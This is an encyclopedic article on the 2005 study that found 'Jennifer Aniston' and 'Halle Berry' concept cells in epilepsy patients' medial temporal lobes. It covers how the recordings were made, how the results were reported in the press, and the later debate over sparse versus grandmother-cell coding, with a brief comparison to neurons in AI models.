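# The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" and "Halle Berry neuron": the 2005 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues and research on concept cells since

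## Recording single neurons in patients, and the idea of a grandmother cell

The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is the popular name for a brain cell in an epilepsy patient that fired when the patient looked at any of several quite different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another patient had a "Halle Berry neuron", which fired in response to pictures of that actress and to her written name. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described both in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), and researchers now call neurons of this kind concept cells. These cells bear on the old question of how the firing of neurons represents a particular person or thing. The simplest proposed answer is a "grandmother cell", a neuron that represents your grandmother and nothing else. Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found such cells, and neuroscientists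 still disagree about what these neurons encode.

### Wires in the medial temporal lobe

A neuron sends signals to other neurons as spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. A given neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly study their number and timing. They say that a neuron responds to a picture if it fires clearly more than usual shortly after the picture appears.

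An electrode can record the spikes of a single neuron only if its metal tip lies very close to the cell. Scalp electrodes and brain scanners only measure the summed activity of enormous numbers of cells. In some parts of the brain this sum is informative because neighbouring neurons have similar functions. Quian Quiroga (2019), in *Plugging in to Human Memory*, points out that this is not the case in the region where concept cells were found. Two adjacent neurons there may respond to completely unrelated people, so a scanner could not show a patch of tissue becoming active for one person.

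That region is the medial temporal lobe (MTL), the inner part of the temporal lobe. It includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal cortex. It receives input from the last stages of the visual system, but its best-established role is in memory. The classic evidence comes from the patient H.M., whose surgeon removed much of the MTL on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still see and talk normally, but he kept almost no new memories of facts or events.

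Epilepsy is also why researchers can record there. Drugs fail to control the seizures of roughly a quarter of people with epilepsy. Some of them can have surgery to remove the seizure focus, the tissue where the seizures start. When scans and scalp recordings do not show where the focus is, doctors may insert thin, flexible probes called depth electrodes into several suspect areas, very often in the MTL. The patient stays on the ward for a few days to a couple of weeks, until the electrodes have recorded enough seizures.

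Each probe is hollow, and researchers can pass a bundle of fine wires down the middle so the ends stick out a few millimetres past the tip. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, used bundles of eight recording wires. Such wires are about 40 micrometres thick, less than the width of most human hairs. The doctors use the contacts along the probe, and the researchers use the wires while the patient looks at pictures on a laptop. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) introduced this design in the early 1970s, and according to Quian Quiroga it has hardly changed since. It is still in use. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A human single-neuron dataset for object recognition*, recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus of epilepsy patients as they viewed pictures of objects.

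### From a wire to a neuron

A wire picks up spikes from every neuron near its tip, and the researcher has to work out which spike came from which neuron. This step, spike sorting, begins with a filter that removes slow voltage changes. Software then marks each time the remaining signal crosses a threshold set above the noise. The spikes of one neuron have a fairly constant shape at the wire, and that shape depends partly on how far away the neuron is. The software measures the shapes and groups similar ones into clusters.

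Researchers call a cluster of spikes a single unit if it appears to come from one neuron, and a multi-unit if it seems to mix spikes from a few neurons that are too similar to separate. One check is to look for gaps between spikes that are too short for a single neuron, which cannot fire again for a short time after each spike. Kreiman (2002), in *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition*, accepted a cluster as a unit only if fewer than 2% of the gaps between its successive spikes were shorter than two milliseconds. Identifying a single unit is therefore a judgement about the data, because researchers do not see the cell itself.

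Sorting matters a good deal for this kind of neuron. In one 16-minute recording from a patient's hippocampus, Rey and colleagues counted 17,439 spikes on a single wire and sorted them into five clusters. A single unit with 4% of the spikes responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with only 1%, fired to a picture of the Taj Mahal and stayed nearly silent for everything else. The Taj Mahal response was not visible in the unsorted spikes. Poor sorting can also make two neurons look like one that responds to two unrelated things.

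### What the method cannot do

Doctors alone decide where the probes go, and nobody can move the wires afterwards. Kreiman found no neurons on more than 80% of the wires, and brain scans could not show him which subdivision of the hippocampus a wire had ended up in. He had fewer than eight patients a year, each for about a week, and had to fit his experiments around nurses, doctors and visiting family. His doctoral thesis draws on more than a thousand neurons from 36 patients, which is a large set for this field but a tiny sample of the brain's roughly 100 billion.

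Very quiet neurons are easy to miss. Before an experiment, Kreiman watched the signal on each wire for about 20 seconds to see whether it carried a neuron. A neuron firing at random, at an average of 0.25 spikes per second, would produce five spikes in that time on average, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁵, or less than 1%. The quietest neuron in his data fired 0.03 times per second, and the chance of seeing no spikes from such a neuron in 20 seconds is about 55%. He often repeated the check the next day, which helps, but he raised the possibility of a neuron that stays silent until the patient sees a particular picture, such as one of Clinton. Fixed wires are less biased against quiet neurons in one respect, because researchers who can steer an electrode through an animal's brain tend to stop at neurons that are already firing rapidly and pass over the quiet ones.

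A brain with epilepsy may also work differently from other brains. Quian Quiroga thinks this is very unlikely to explain the results. Neurons near the seizure focus and neurons in the opposite hemisphere respond in similar ways, and epilepsy ought to make neurons more excitable, so that they would respond to more pictures rather than very few. Kreiman had data on the seizure focus for some of his patients. Only 11% of their units lay inside it, and those that responded selectively to pictures did not differ clearly from the selective units outside. Drugs and doses vary between patients, and doctors reduce medication during the hospital stay to let seizures occur, yet the responses look much the same throughout. None of this is a control experiment, though it may be a strong argument.

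 A real control would need wires in the brains of healthy volunteers, and surgeons do not implant those for research alone.

### Two extreme codes, and the ground between them

If a wire picks up a neuron that fires in response to one familiar face, the interpretation depends on the neural code, which is how the activity of neurons in general represents people and things.

In a distributed code, the joint activity of many neurons represents each person, and each neuron helps represent many people. For example, if one neuron fires to Ann and Ben and another fires to Ben and Cara, neither neuron's activity reliably indicates who the person is, but their combined activity does. Only the first fires to Ann, only the second fires to Cara, and both fire to Ben. A distributed code can also represent more people with the same number of neurons. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can form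 1,024 different patterns, whereas ten neurons with one person apiece can represent only ten people.

At the other extreme, a grandmother cell represents one person or thing and nothing else. One objection is that you would forget your grandmother if the cell died, but this applies only if a single cell represents each person. Authors disagree on whether several neurons may represent the same person. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, allows many identical cells for one grandmother, so losing one or two need not matter.

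Sparse codes lie between these extremes. In a sparse code, each stimulus activates a small fraction of the neurons, and each neuron responds to a small fraction of the stimuli. If someone knows 10,000 people by sight and each neuron responds to one in a hundred of them, each neuron responds to about 100 people, whereas a grandmother cell would respond to only one. Sparse codes may suit memory particularly well. When two people activate mostly different neurons, the brain can learn something new about one of them without much disturbing what it has stored about the other.

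Two properties help to place a neuron on this scale. A neuron is selective if it responds to only a few of the stimuli shown, for instance to two pictures out of a hundred. It is invariant if it responds to the same person or thing even when the pictures or words that present it differ greatly, for instance to a friend's face from the front, in profile and in a pencil sketch. A neuron can have one property without the other. One that fires to a single photograph of a woman but to no other picture of her is highly selective, but it may be responding to her red hat. A grandmother cell would need both properties to an extreme degree.

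### Konorski, Lettvin and Barlow

The idea of a single cell at the top of the brain's hierarchy is older than the term "grandmother cell". In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote of a "pontifical" cell to which our consciousness is attached. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell".

Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, turned the idea into a detailed scientific proposal. In a 1967 book, he argued that single neurons, which he called gnostic units, respond to such things as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that neurons at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific patterns while tolerating more change in where the pattern falls on the eye. Konorski supposed that this progression continues until neurons respond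 to whole objects. He also drew on evidence that some patients with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces, and that monkeys with lesions of the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, become bad at telling objects apart. From this he predicted that whole regions of cortex are devoted to particular categories. Gross finds his map remarkably close to what brain imaging later showed.

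Jerry Lettvin, who gave the grandmother cell its name, did not know of Konorski's proposal. He told a tall story, rather than proposing a theory, in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in about 1969. In the story, a Russian neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed, seen from before or behind". He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. He understands what a mother is but has no idea that he had one. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells. Even in this story, each person is represented by thousands of cells. The term spread quickly, and textbooks came to use it largely as a contrast to distributed codes.

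In 1972 Horace Barlow made another serious proposal, partly against the grandmother cell. He thought one cell could not convey every aspect of a percept, such as whether your grandmother is laughing, far away or wearing a hat. He suggested that a small number of active neurons represents each percept, which is now called a sparse code. He named these neurons "cardinal" cells because cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them.

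### What neuroscientists knew by 2004

Later findings supported Konorski's prediction about faces. From 1969 Gross and his colleagues at MIT reported neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. Gross had reviewed Konorski's book and thought it had probably primed his group to notice them. Other laboratories confirmed the face cells in the 1980s, and many people took them as evidence for grandmother cells, though Gross mostly did not. Even the most selective face cells usually fired, if more weakly, to several different faces, so it probably takes a group of them to identify an individual. The cells also had a limited kind of invariance, to changes in size, position and viewing angle, according to Quian Quiroga and colleagues' summary of the monkey work.

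Recordings in people had begun to suggest more specific responses in the MTL. Heit, Smith and Halgren (1988), in *Neural encoding of individual words and faces by the human hippocampus and amygdala*, found neurons that responded most strongly to one of the ten words in a memory task, and others that responded most strongly to one face. This is weak evidence of selectivity, because a neuron that responds most strongly to one word in ten might also respond to thousands of words outside the list.

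In 1997 Itzhak Fried, the neurosurgeon who ran the UCLA recordings, and his colleagues reported MTL neurons that distinguished faces from inanimate objects. Some responded to a particular emotional expression, or to a combination of expression and gender. In 2000 Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Fried reported recordings from 427 neurons in the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and amygdala. Of these, 14% responded selectively to categories of pictures, such as faces, animals, famous people, or houses and natural scenes.

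A neuron that fires to animals in general is not a candidate for a grandmother cell, however reliably it fires. Kreiman also described units that responded to only one or a few of the individual pictures, and took them as a sign of a sparse code. These are closer to grandmother cells, but a response to one photograph of a person could be to the person or to something else in the photograph. To find out which, an experimenter has to identify such a neuron while the patient is still on the ward, and then show the patient pictures of the same person that look as different from each other as possible.

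## The 2005 experiment and how it was reported

### Screening and testing

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded neurons in eight patients at UCLA, aged 17 to 47. In earlier recordings, they had by chance found one unit that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, another that responded only to pictures of the Beatles, and a third that responded only to pictures of the basketball player Michael Jordan. They designed the 2005 experiment to look for such neurons systematically.

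The experiment began with a screening session, usually early in the morning. The patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmark buildings, animals and objects, some of which the researchers had chosen after interviewing the patient. The researchers quickly analysed the data and noted every picture that had excited at least one unit. In a later testing session, they showed three to eight pictures of each of those people or things, varying clothing, size, viewpoint and so on as much as possible. If the screening had produced too few responses, they used the pictures that had come closest to producing one. An average testing session had 89 pictures and covered 14 people or things. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, the patient also saw written names.

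Recording conditions can change within a few hours, so the researchers tried to start testing soon after the screening, while the wires were probably still picking up the same units. A session lasted about half an hour, which limited the number of pictures. Each picture appeared six times in random order, for one second each time, at roughly the size of a fingertip at arm's length. After each picture, the patient pressed one key if it had contained a human face and another if it had not. This task kept the patients attentive, and they made almost no mistakes. The hand movements cannot explain the results, because the neurons began to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared and the key presses came at one second or later.

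### What counted as a response

Over the 21 testing sessions, the wires picked up 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units). For each unit and each picture, the researchers counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median of the six presentations. They compared this with a baseline, the unit's average count in an equally long period before the pictures appeared. They considered the unit to have responded to the picture if the median was more than five standard deviations above the baseline and at least two spikes.

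With six presentations, the median can reach two spikes only if at least three presentations produced two or more, so a single stray burst does not count as a response. For very quiet neurons, the two-spike minimum is the stricter condition. The Aniston unit averaged 0.02 spikes in the baseline period, and five standard deviations above that was 0.82 spikes, so without the minimum a median of one spike would have been enough.

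By this criterion, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 units responded to 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three out of 89. They were therefore selective, but the researchers needed another test for invariance.

### The test for invariance

If a unit that responds to one picture of a person is invariant, other pictures of that person should also produce more spikes than pictures of anything else. Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool for judging how well a signal separates two groups.

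To draw the curve, the researchers started with a threshold higher than any picture's spike count and gradually lowered it. At each step, they plotted the fraction of the person's pictures above the threshold (the hit rate) against the fraction of all other pictures above it (the false positive rate). If the person's pictures all have higher spike counts than the others, the curve rises straight to the top before it moves to the right, and the area under it is 1. If their spike counts are randomly mixed with those of the others, the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5.

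If each picture of the person is paired with each of the remaining pictures, the area is the fraction of pairs in which the picture of the person produced more spikes, with ties counting as half. The patient with the Aniston unit saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone, so there were 7 × 80 = 560 pairs. All seven produced more spikes than any of the other 80, so the area was 560/560, or 1.00. If one of the 80 had produced more spikes than all seven, the count would have dropped by seven pairs and the area would have been 553/560, or about 0.99.

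To check that a high area was not due to chance, the researchers drew 99 random sets of pictures for each unit, each as large as the set showing the person, and computed the area for each set. They called a unit invariant only if its area for the person's pictures was larger than all 99. If those pictures were no different from a random set, the unit would pass about one time in a hundred, so chance alone should produce only a few invariant units among 132.

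The test slightly favors finding invariance. It was applied only to units that at least one picture of the person had already excited, so that picture was bound to rank high. If one of seven pictures ranks first and the other six rank at random, the expected area is (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or about 0.57 instead of 0.50. This bias is much too small to explain the result, since the median area for the units that passed was 0.94. But the lowest was 0.76, so for that unit a picture of someone or something else outranked a picture of the person in roughly a quarter of the pairs. Some units classed as "invariant" were therefore much less clear-cut than the famous ones.

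### The results

Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, of which 30 were single units and 21 were multi-units. Thirty-eight of the 51 responded to a particular person, six to a landmark building, five to a kind of animal, such as spiders or seals, and two to a food. Two other ways of analysing the data gave similar totals of 49 and 55. Twenty-seven of the 51 units were in the hippocampus and the rest were in the other three parts of the MTL, but the researchers thought they had too little data to compare the areas.

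Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of those were multi-units, so each response might have come from a different neuron recorded on the same wire. That explanation is harder to apply to the other two, which were single units.

Eight of the 132 responsive units fired in response to pictures of a particular person or thing and to its written name, but not to other names. These are the most striking cases, because a written name looks nothing like a picture.

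The Aniston unit was a single unit in the left hippocampus. It fired almost five spikes on average between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of her appeared, and almost none at other times. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, though the researchers added "but see" and cited a supplementary figure. This is a difficulty for the idea that the neuron represented Aniston, since she is the same person with Pitt beside her. The lack of response also improved the ROC result, because the researchers counted the pictures with Pitt among the 80 others. If they had counted them as pictures of Aniston, the area under the curve would have been below 1.00.

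The Halle Berry unit, recorded in the right hippocampus of a different patient, is better evidence for an abstract representation. It fired to photographs of Berry, to a drawing of her but not to other drawings, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, whom she had recently played in a film. It did not fire to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. It also fired to the letters of her name, which a response to her hair or the shape of her face would not explain. Its overall area under the ROC curve was 0.99.

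The third example was a multi-unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of a Baha'i temple. The patient had identified the temple as the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark. The response may have followed what the patient believed the building to be, or it may have followed the buildings' shape, since the patient presumably confused them because they look alike. The response to the words "Sydney Opera", and not to "Eiffel Tower", favours the first explanation, but a multi-unit can combine signals from several neurons, so one neuron may have responded to the buildings and another to the words.

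### Why the authors did not claim one neuron per person

Neither 51 out of 993 nor 51 out of 132 is an estimate of the share of MTL neurons that are invariant. The researchers chose the test pictures because they had excited a unit in the screening, and they had chosen some of the screening pictures to suit the patient. Both choices made responses more likely than they would be for random pictures. On the other hand, the researchers tested each unit with only about 14 people and things, so a neuron that fired only to someone not pictured would have counted as unresponsive.

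Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to imply that single neurons were "coding uniquely for discrete percepts". Their reasons included that some units had responded to more than one person or object, and that they had time to show only a tiny portion of the things a neuron might respond to.

Their remaining reason was that they had found pictures that excited these neurons quickly, which suggests that each neuron responds to several things. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things by sight, and a neuron responds to exactly one of them. If the pictures were a random sample of those 10,000, a screening with 94 pictures would have less than a 1% chance of including the right one. The researchers would have had to be extremely lucky to find many such neurons. The argument is not conclusive, because the pictures were not a random sample and very familiar people may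 have more neurons that respond to them. The group later developed the argument into a numerical estimate.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues claimed a "sparse, explicit and invariant" code. By "explicit" they meant that one could, in principle, tell from a very small number of neurons that a particular person was in the picture. They argued that in a broadly distributed code each neuron should respond to many pictures with similar basic features, but most of the neurons they recorded did not respond to the great majority of pictures. This is good evidence against a very broad code, but it does not distinguish a grandmother cell from a neuron that responds to a few dozen people, since both would fail to respond to nearly all of a set of 89 pictures.

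They also suggested that the invariance arises because the patient has learned to associate many different pictures of a person, and the written name, with that person. On this view, the neurons probably have more to do with memory than with vision.

### The press coverage

Most of the coverage left out these reasons, and some of the problems began with the universities' press releases. UCLA titled its release *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005) and announced that individual neurons "are able to recognize people, landmarks and objects". Itzhak Fried, one of the two senior investigators, called them "thinking cells". Caltech (2005), where the other senior investigator, Christof Koch, worked, sent out much the same text. Both universities reported that the Aniston neuron had responded to 30 out of 87 images, which made it seem far less selective than it was.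 It had responded to the seven pictures of Aniston by herself, and 30 was the number of pictures the researchers showed in a figure.

Steve Connor (2005) wrote in The Independent's *Celebrity watch*, "It takes one brain cell to recognise a Hollywood celebrity", and added that faces such as Aniston's, Berry's and Pitt's each stimulate a cell that "seems to recognise that face alone". The main text of the 2005 paper describes no Brad Pitt neuron. Connor's bigger mistake was to suggest that the cell does the recognising. Scientific American's *One Face, One Neuron* makes the same mistake in its opening sentence, where instant recognition "seems to occur because of a single neuron". The experiment showed that a neuron fires when a patient sees a familiar person. It did not test whether the patient needs that neuron to recognise the person, and the case of H.M., who could still see normally without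 much of his MTL, suggests that the patient does not.

In the New Scientist article *Why your brain has a ‘Jennifer Aniston cell’*, Gosline (2005) told fans of the sitcom Friends that they probably had at least one such cell. That may be true, but it is a lot to infer from one neuron in one patient. She also explained that, with more time and pictures, the team might well have found other images that excited the Halle Berry neuron. In the New York Times article *A Neuron With Halle Berry's Name on It*, Blakeslee (2005) wrote that the brain may contain grandmother cells, which she defined as "one or a few neurons". She reported Koch's warning that it was too soon to conclude that one neuron is dedicated to one object. Her suggestion that a fan has "a single cell or a small handful" for Berry is still hard to believe, because the wires would almost certainly have missed so few cells. They picked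 up about 47 units per session, out of many millions of neurons in the MTL.

Nature's own news story was the most accurate. In *Jennifer Aniston strikes a nerve*, Khamsi (2005) opened by asking whether a single cell might be devoted to Aniston and answered "Maybe so", but she then reported that the team thought these cells probably respond to a range of items that the study had not included. She also quoted Martin Tovee, who had done similar research in monkeys, as saying "nobody's saying that it's a grandmother cell".

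Some specialists found the result nearly as surprising as the journalists did. Aina Puce (2005), a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper for the recommendation service Faculty of 1000, wrote that it challenged models in which many neurons together code a person's identity. Charles Connor (2005), in *Friends and grandmothers*, the commentary Nature published alongside the paper, thought the Aniston neuron came closer to a grandmother cell than anything before it, and described the sparseness as "bordering on grandmotherliness". He reasoned that Jennifer Aniston and Julia Roberts have the same basic arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. If neurons represented faces by such visual features, the two women should activate many of the same neurons, and a neuron that fired to only one of them should be rare.

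Connor then gave a reason to doubt this impression. One neuron had responded both to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in Friends. Judged by appearance, a neuron that fires to two people out of dozens is highly selective, but the patient's memory may link all the characters in the show, and the neuron might respond to several of them. Connor called this possibility "a distributed representation in sitcom space". Another neuron had responded to pictures of Aniston with Pitt and to the Sydney Opera House. The researchers often used both, and Connor suggested that the patient might have come to associate them by seeing them close together during the recordings. He got the number of units slightly wrong, giving 44 out of 137 as selective for a single object where the paper has 43 out of 132. Even so, he explained more fully than the news stories that whether a neuron looks like a grandmother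 cell depends on which pictures the patient is shown.

### The name in AI research

In 2021 the AI company OpenAI compared the Halle Berry neuron to an artificial neuron in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. *Multimodal neurons*, published by OpenAI, described a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. Both neurons respond to a mixture of photographs, drawings and text. But Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by combinations of neurons. They avoided the term "grandmother neuron" because the neurons also fire to associated things.

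Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked in language models for neurons that respond to one person or thing. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other things, they picked out the neuron in the model Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently to the name. In 131 cases, reversing that neuron's signal impaired the model's recall of facts about that person or thing but largely spared its recall of facts about others. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron they picked out for Madrid was also the one for the football club Atlético de Madrid.

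## How many people one neuron responds to: the authors' clarification, 2006 to 2010

### Why one neuron per person is almost impossible

If only one neuron in the patient's brain responded to Aniston, and the same were true of every other person and thing the patient knew, the researchers would almost never have found a match. The MTL contains roughly a billion neurons across both sides of the brain. In 2005 the researchers recorded about 47 units per session and showed about 94 pictures in a screening. The chance that the one neuron for a given picture is among the 47 units is 47 in a billion, so the chance of any match in a session is about 47 × 94 / 1,000,000,000, or four in a million. At one session a day, the first match would take about 600 years on average.

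The researchers found several responsive units in a typical session, so each picture must activate a great many neurons. If a picture activates a fraction *a* of all neurons, the expected number of matches in a session with 47 units and 94 pictures is 47 × 94 × *a*, or about four when *a* is 0.1%. Even *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, a book chapter sympathetic to grandmother cells, concedes that the hit rate for finding them "seems too high".

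### Estimating the fraction

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch, used this reasoning to estimate *a*. This is the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen picture. It is 1/U for a grandmother cell in a brain that knows U people and things, and about 1/2 for a neuron in a fully distributed code.

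To estimate *a* for a single neuron, the researchers count the pictures it responds to, k out of the n shown. They begin by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given value, the probability of exactly k responses is proportional to *a*ᵏ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule then gives a curve showing how probable each value of *a* is, given the data. If the neuron responds to none of 100 pictures, the curve peaks at zero but its mean is 1/102, or about 1%. If it responds to one, the peak is at 1% and the mean is about 2%. The researchers can learn little about a single neuron from a hundred pictures, because a true grandmother cell whose person happened to be among them would give the same curve as a neuron that responds to one in a hundred of everything the patient knows.

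If forty units recorded together all fail to respond to the same pictures, that is much stronger evidence of a small *a* than one unit failing to respond. For each session, Waydo and colleagues counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that excited at least one unit. They then calculated the probability of that pair of counts for each value of *a*, which gave one curve per session.

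They had 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Using the 2005 criterion for a response, the average of the 34 curves peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%, with a 95% probability that *a* was below 1.4%. A looser criterion, three standard deviations above baseline instead of five, roughly doubled the mean to 1.2%. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. Rey and colleagues give a higher figure, 1 to 3% of pictures, which is close to the 2005 average for units that responded to at least one picture. The estimate of *a* also includes the many units that responded to none.

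The method assumes that a neuron either responds or does not, that neurons respond independently of each other, and that they all share the same *a*. The last assumption looks doubtful given the paper's own numbers. With *a* at 0.54%, a typical session of 42 units and 88 pictures should have produced about 16 responsive units and 18 pictures that excited a unit. The actual averages were 8 units and 16 pictures. About half the expected number of units responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, which suggests that a minority of neurons produced most of the responses. Waydo and colleagues, however, thought the model fitted well and pointed out that sessions varied in size.

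### The neurons nobody detects

Some of the recorded units may have nothing to do with representing people and things, and counting them would make the code look sparser than it is. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units to check this, the mean rose only from 0.54% to 0.9%.

Undetected neurons could shift the estimate far more, in the other direction. A neuron that never fires during a session leaves no spikes to sort, so researchers don't count it as a unit. By one estimate, as many as 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus, yet researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. If the missing neurons take part in the same code, they should be counted as neurons that responded to nothing. With 29 of them for every recorded unit, the average *a* would fall from 0.54% to 0.018%. The pictures also showed people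 and places that the patients knew well, which may excite more neurons than less familiar things. Waydo and colleagues therefore treated their estimate as an upper bound.

### The 2008 paper and the Discover column

A typical picture activates about 5 million of a billion neurons if *a* is 0.54%, or a little over 2 million if it is 0.23%. Waydo and colleagues also used an estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 different objects. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

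The group stated its conclusion in the title of its next paper on the subject, *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe*, by Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008). According to Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, the paper estimated that about two in every thousand neurons, or 2 million neurons, respond to each familiar thing, and that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things. These estimates are not quite consistent, because two in a thousand of 10,000 to 30,000 things is 20 to 60, but both ranges mean that a neuron responds to dozens of things rather than one.

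Quian Quiroga and colleagues accepted that such sparse and abstract responses could in principle come from grandmother cells, but considered it unlikely. Besides the estimate, they had a direct counterexample in the Aniston neuron, which also responded to Lisa Kudrow when they recorded from it again the next day.

In 2008 they mainly asked how the firing of these neurons might reflect the conversion of what a person sees into long-term memories. A role in memory could change the figure of 50 to 150, which depends on the assumption that the MTL represents everything a person can recognise. Waydo and colleagues had mentioned the possibility that the neurons signal how recent or familiar a thing is, and that the MTL keeps track of only a few hundred things at a time. In that case, a neuron that responds to 0.54% of 300 things would respond to one or two of them, although each thing would still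 activate millions of neurons.

The science writer Carl Zimmer brought the estimate to the public in his Discover magazine column. In *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?*, Zimmer (2009) reported that about 0.1% of MTL neurons, or about 1 million, respond to any given image, and that each neuron can respond to a few dozen images. He also noted the researchers' caveat that they had tested only a small set of pictures. His account was a clear improvement on most of the 2005 coverage. In a follow-up that July, however, he wrote that "perhaps hundreds" of neurons respond to an individual, thousands of times fewer. If 300 neurons responded to each person, the researchers would find a match in about one session in 750.

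### Could each person have a million neurons to themselves?

The sampling argument rules out one neuron per person, but it doesn't rule out a large group of neurons for each person, with no neuron shared between groups. If each group takes up a fraction *a* of the neurons, though, there is room for only 1/*a* groups.

| Value of *a* | Neurons per person or thing | Things per neuron, if the patient knows 10,000 to 30,000 | Most things the MTL could represent if each neuron had only one |
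|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% (Waydo and colleagues, mean) | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 | 185 |
| 0.23% (Waydo and colleagues, peak) | 2.3 million | 23 to 69 | 435 |
| 0.1% (Zimmer) | 1 million | 10 to 30 | 1,000 |

Plaut and McClelland made this point against the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be of the same person. They replied that at 0.2%, the MTL could represent at most 500 things, "which is far too few". Their reply holds if all neurons share one value of *a* and the pictures are typical of what the patient knows. If much larger groups of neurons respond to relatives and film stars than to other people, the MTL has room for more groups than the table suggests.

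In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists John Collins and Dezhe Jin argued against the assumption of a single *a*. The usual objection to grandmother cells is that they waste neurons, since a distributed code can represent far more with the same number. Collins and Jin agreed that the brain needs a distributed code for sensory input, because it has to cope with any possible scene. But a memory only has to recognise what it has stored, and they calculated that grandmother cells can do this as efficiently as any other design. A brain with grandmother cells should therefore contain two populations of neurons, one that uses a distributed code for the input and a much less active one that recognises particular things.

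They illustrated this with an existing model of memory. It has 1,000 input neurons, and each person activates 50 of them, one for each property, such as name or hair colour. To store a person, the model connects an unused memory cell to that person's 50 input neurons. All 50 are active when the person appears again. An unrelated person activates only 2 or 3 of them on average, so a suitable threshold keeps the cell silent when that person appears. The stored person's name alone would not make the cell fire, but a quarter of the person's properties would give it 12 or 13 active inputs, which can be enough to make it fire and activate the rest of the 50 input neurons.

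Another model, by the physicist John Hopfield, does the same job without any grandmother cells. It stores each person in the connections among the 1,000 neurons themselves, and each neuron responds to about 5% of people. But an experimenter who tested it with fewer than 10 or 20 people would find many neurons that responded to only one of them.

Collins and Jin then fitted two populations to the 2005 data. Fewer than 5% of the detected cells belonged to the distributed population, and the others responded far more rarely. They thought silent cells might outnumber the reported ones by 30 to one. After allowing for these, they found that the rarely responding population could represent 100,000 or more things, one per cell.

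Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, repeated the analysis on later recordings with published counts of how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. These counts are a good test of a single value of *a*, because it predicts their relative sizes. It fitted them extremely badly. A model with two populations fitted the hippocampus well but other regions less well, particularly the parahippocampal cortex. In the hippocampal fit, 7% of units responded to 2.6% of pictures and the other 93% to only 0.1%.

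Out of 1,000 such units shown 100 pictures, the 70 more responsive ones would produce about 182 responses in total, and the other 930 about 93. Nearly all the units that responded to two or more pictures would be among those 70. The average response rate over all 1,000 is about 0.28%, well within the range Waydo and colleagues gave, so their estimate may be reasonable as an average but describe hardly any individual neuron.

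This is strong evidence that MTL neurons differ greatly in how selective they are, but much weaker evidence that the quiet ones are grandmother cells. A neuron that responds to 0.1% of 10,000 to 30,000 things responds to 10 to 30 of them. To get down to one, Collins and Jin have to count neurons that nobody has recorded, and assume that these would respond to the right picture and have no other function.

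### Bowers and the reply from Quian Quiroga and Kreiman

Bowers defended grandmother cells without relying on undetected neurons. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that psychologists had been too quick to accept distributed codes. He later restated his version of the hypothesis in a blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. In this version, a grandmother cell responds most strongly to one familiar person or thing and may respond more weakly to similar ones. The brain identifies that person or thing when the cell's firing passes a threshold. Several cells may represent the same person, and the hypothesis does not require cells for strangers.

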